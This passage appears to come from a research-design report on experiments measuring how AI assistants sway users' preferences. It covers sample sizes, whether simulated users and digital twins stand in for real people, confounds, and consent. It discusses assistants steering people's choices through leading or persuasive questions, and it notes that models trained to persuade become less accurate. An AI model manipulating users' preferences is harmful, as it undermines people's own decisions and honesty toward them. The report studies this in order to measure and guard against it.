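|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | Asking people about flossing |
| 0.24 | 273 | Wood and colleagues' average for questions about intentions |
| 0.20 | 393 | Target for Design B |
| 0.14 | 801 | Wilding and colleagues' average for health behaviour |
| 0.06 | 4,361 | Miles and colleagues' average for health behaviour |

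Design B needs 1,572 people to finish, 393 in each of four groups. At that size, it would probably detect persuasion but could easily miss the effect of neutral questions. Because it compares three groups with the same control group, it needs a stricter significance level, which raises the number to 524 per group. If a third do not return after three months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the researchers must recruit 786 per group, or 3,144 in all.

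Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes more people. To detect a difference of 0.2 in the effect of persuasion between people who made choices beforehand and people who did not, the study needs 785 people in each of the four groups. With 393 people per condition, half of whom made choices beforehand, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 or more.

In Design A, 249 people per group would be enough to detect the predicted difference between 8.5 and 2.7 per cent wrong bookings. Showing that the lapse agent's advantage is larger with two tasks than with one would take about 557 people in each of the four groups.

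Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied how people divided their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues varied persuasion, but neither study varied both. Researchers could do so by giving half the people in each of Design B's neutral and leading groups words to copy during the conversation. People who are busy copying might accept a leading question without examining it, or miss the suggestion altogether. The experiment would need 785 people in each of its four groups to detect a difference of 0.2 between the effect of leading questions with the copying task and their effect without it.

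### What simulated people can show

With a simulated person, researchers know the true goal and choose which errors the person makes. If an agent books the wrong trip for a simulated traveller who guesses 30 per cent of the time, it will have the same problem with a real traveller who behaves that way. But if it books the right trip, researchers still don't know whether real people make that kind of error. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that an agent is safe to use.

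A language model playing the user may make errors that nobody programmed, but so far these differ from the errors people make. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 165 airline and shop customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all dealing with the same AI agent. They scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, combining how users wrote, how they reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

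The simulators were too cooperative. Short messages made up 29 per cent of people's turns but only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and simulators tended to give all the details at once. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, although the test was small. The people were also playing assigned roles, so real customers might be even less patient.

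Simulators also seem unreliable for testing influence. Several studies use "digital twins", language models that are given a real person's answers to hundreds of questions and then predict that person's other answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared twins with their human counterparts in 12 experiments on judgement and choice, three of which are close to what Design B would test.

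| Experiment | Effect in people (standard deviations) | Effect in their twins |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: describing the same outcomes differently | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Anchoring: mentioning a number before asking for an estimate | 0.925 | 0.119 |
| Sunk cost: mentioning money already spent | −0.620 | 0.908 |

A researcher who tested leading questions only on these twins could find roughly the right effect, almost none, or one in the wrong direction. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that twins strongly tended to accept a default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. They suspect that the model's training data described the well-known experiment. If an assistant phrased a question in a new way, there would be no published results for a simulator to repeat.

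Digital twins are even less reliable as stand-ins for individuals. Across 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and their twins' answers. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, but the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. In the framing experiment, the twins matched the average effect fairly well, but their correlation with individual differences was 0.003. A goal-inference agent has to learn what a particular person wants, so a test with these twins could miss its most important mistakes.

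Better models may narrow the gap. In a separate test on political attitudes, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched average human results more closely than GPT-4.1-mini did, but its correlation with individuals was only 0.22. They also found that twins could not replace the missing human participants in a study that was 10 per cent short.

The errors may also differ between groups. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports earlier findings that tests with simulated users hide differences between demographic groups.

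Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For Designs A and B, researchers could use simulation to choose the questions and find software faults, but they would still need human participants to answer the main questions.

### Other explanations for the results

| Problem | How it could mislead | Control |
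|---|---|---|
| People guess the purpose | They choose what they think the researchers hope to see | Use private choices with real consequences, and ask at the end what people thought the study was about |
| Preferences drift naturally | A rise in living costs makes everyone value money more | Measure the no-questions group on the same dates |
| The first measurement contains errors | Ratings appear to change although preferences have not, as Chen and Risen showed | Compare randomised groups instead of each person before and after |
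| Some groups answer more questions than others | The extra measurement acts as a treatment | Give every group the same measurements, apart from the questions under test |
| Dropout differs between groups | People who disliked the persuasion don't return | Pay everyone equally to return, and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people |

*Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* identifies unequal measurement as a particular risk in online trials, where the treatment often includes questions. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, argue that randomisation does not fully remove the effects of taking part in research, because these effects may not simply add to the treatment's effects.

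Unequal dropout can make the conversation appear to change preferences when it didn't. Suppose that half the persuasion group and half the no-questions group prefer to save time, and the rest prefer money. Everyone in the no-questions group returns, but a fifth of the people in the persuasion group who prefer money do not. Among those who return, 56 per cent of the persuasion group prefer time. If the researchers assume that all the missing people prefer money, the figure falls to 50 per cent, the same as in the no-questions group.

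### Consent to being influenced

Telling people everything in advance would weaken the effect that a trial of persuasion measures. In Design B, the researchers could tell every volunteer that some assistants will try to influence how people value time and money, and that everyone will learn at the end which assistant they had. This warning may put people on their guard and make the measured influence smaller than in ordinary use, but without it the researchers would be influencing people who had not agreed to it.

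The follow-up also leaves any influence in place for three months, and the disclosure may not undo it. The researchers should therefore choose a topic where a small shift in preferences does little harm. Even a greater willingness to pay for speed could hurt someone who is short of money, so they should exclude people in financial difficulty. They should also check the assistant's claims, because training and prompting models to persuade has made the models less accurate. Participants should be able to withdraw their data after the disclosure, and an independent ethics committee should be able to stop the trial.

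These safeguards would not justify assigning people to an assistant that steers their decisions about medical treatment or a marriage. For such decisions, researchers could instead test a protection by giving a random half of an existing assistant's users a version that asks neutral questions at fixed times, while the rest keep the ordinary version. A difference between the two groups' later choices would show that the ordinary version's wording or timing had been influencing people, and the researchers would not have added any influence of their own.
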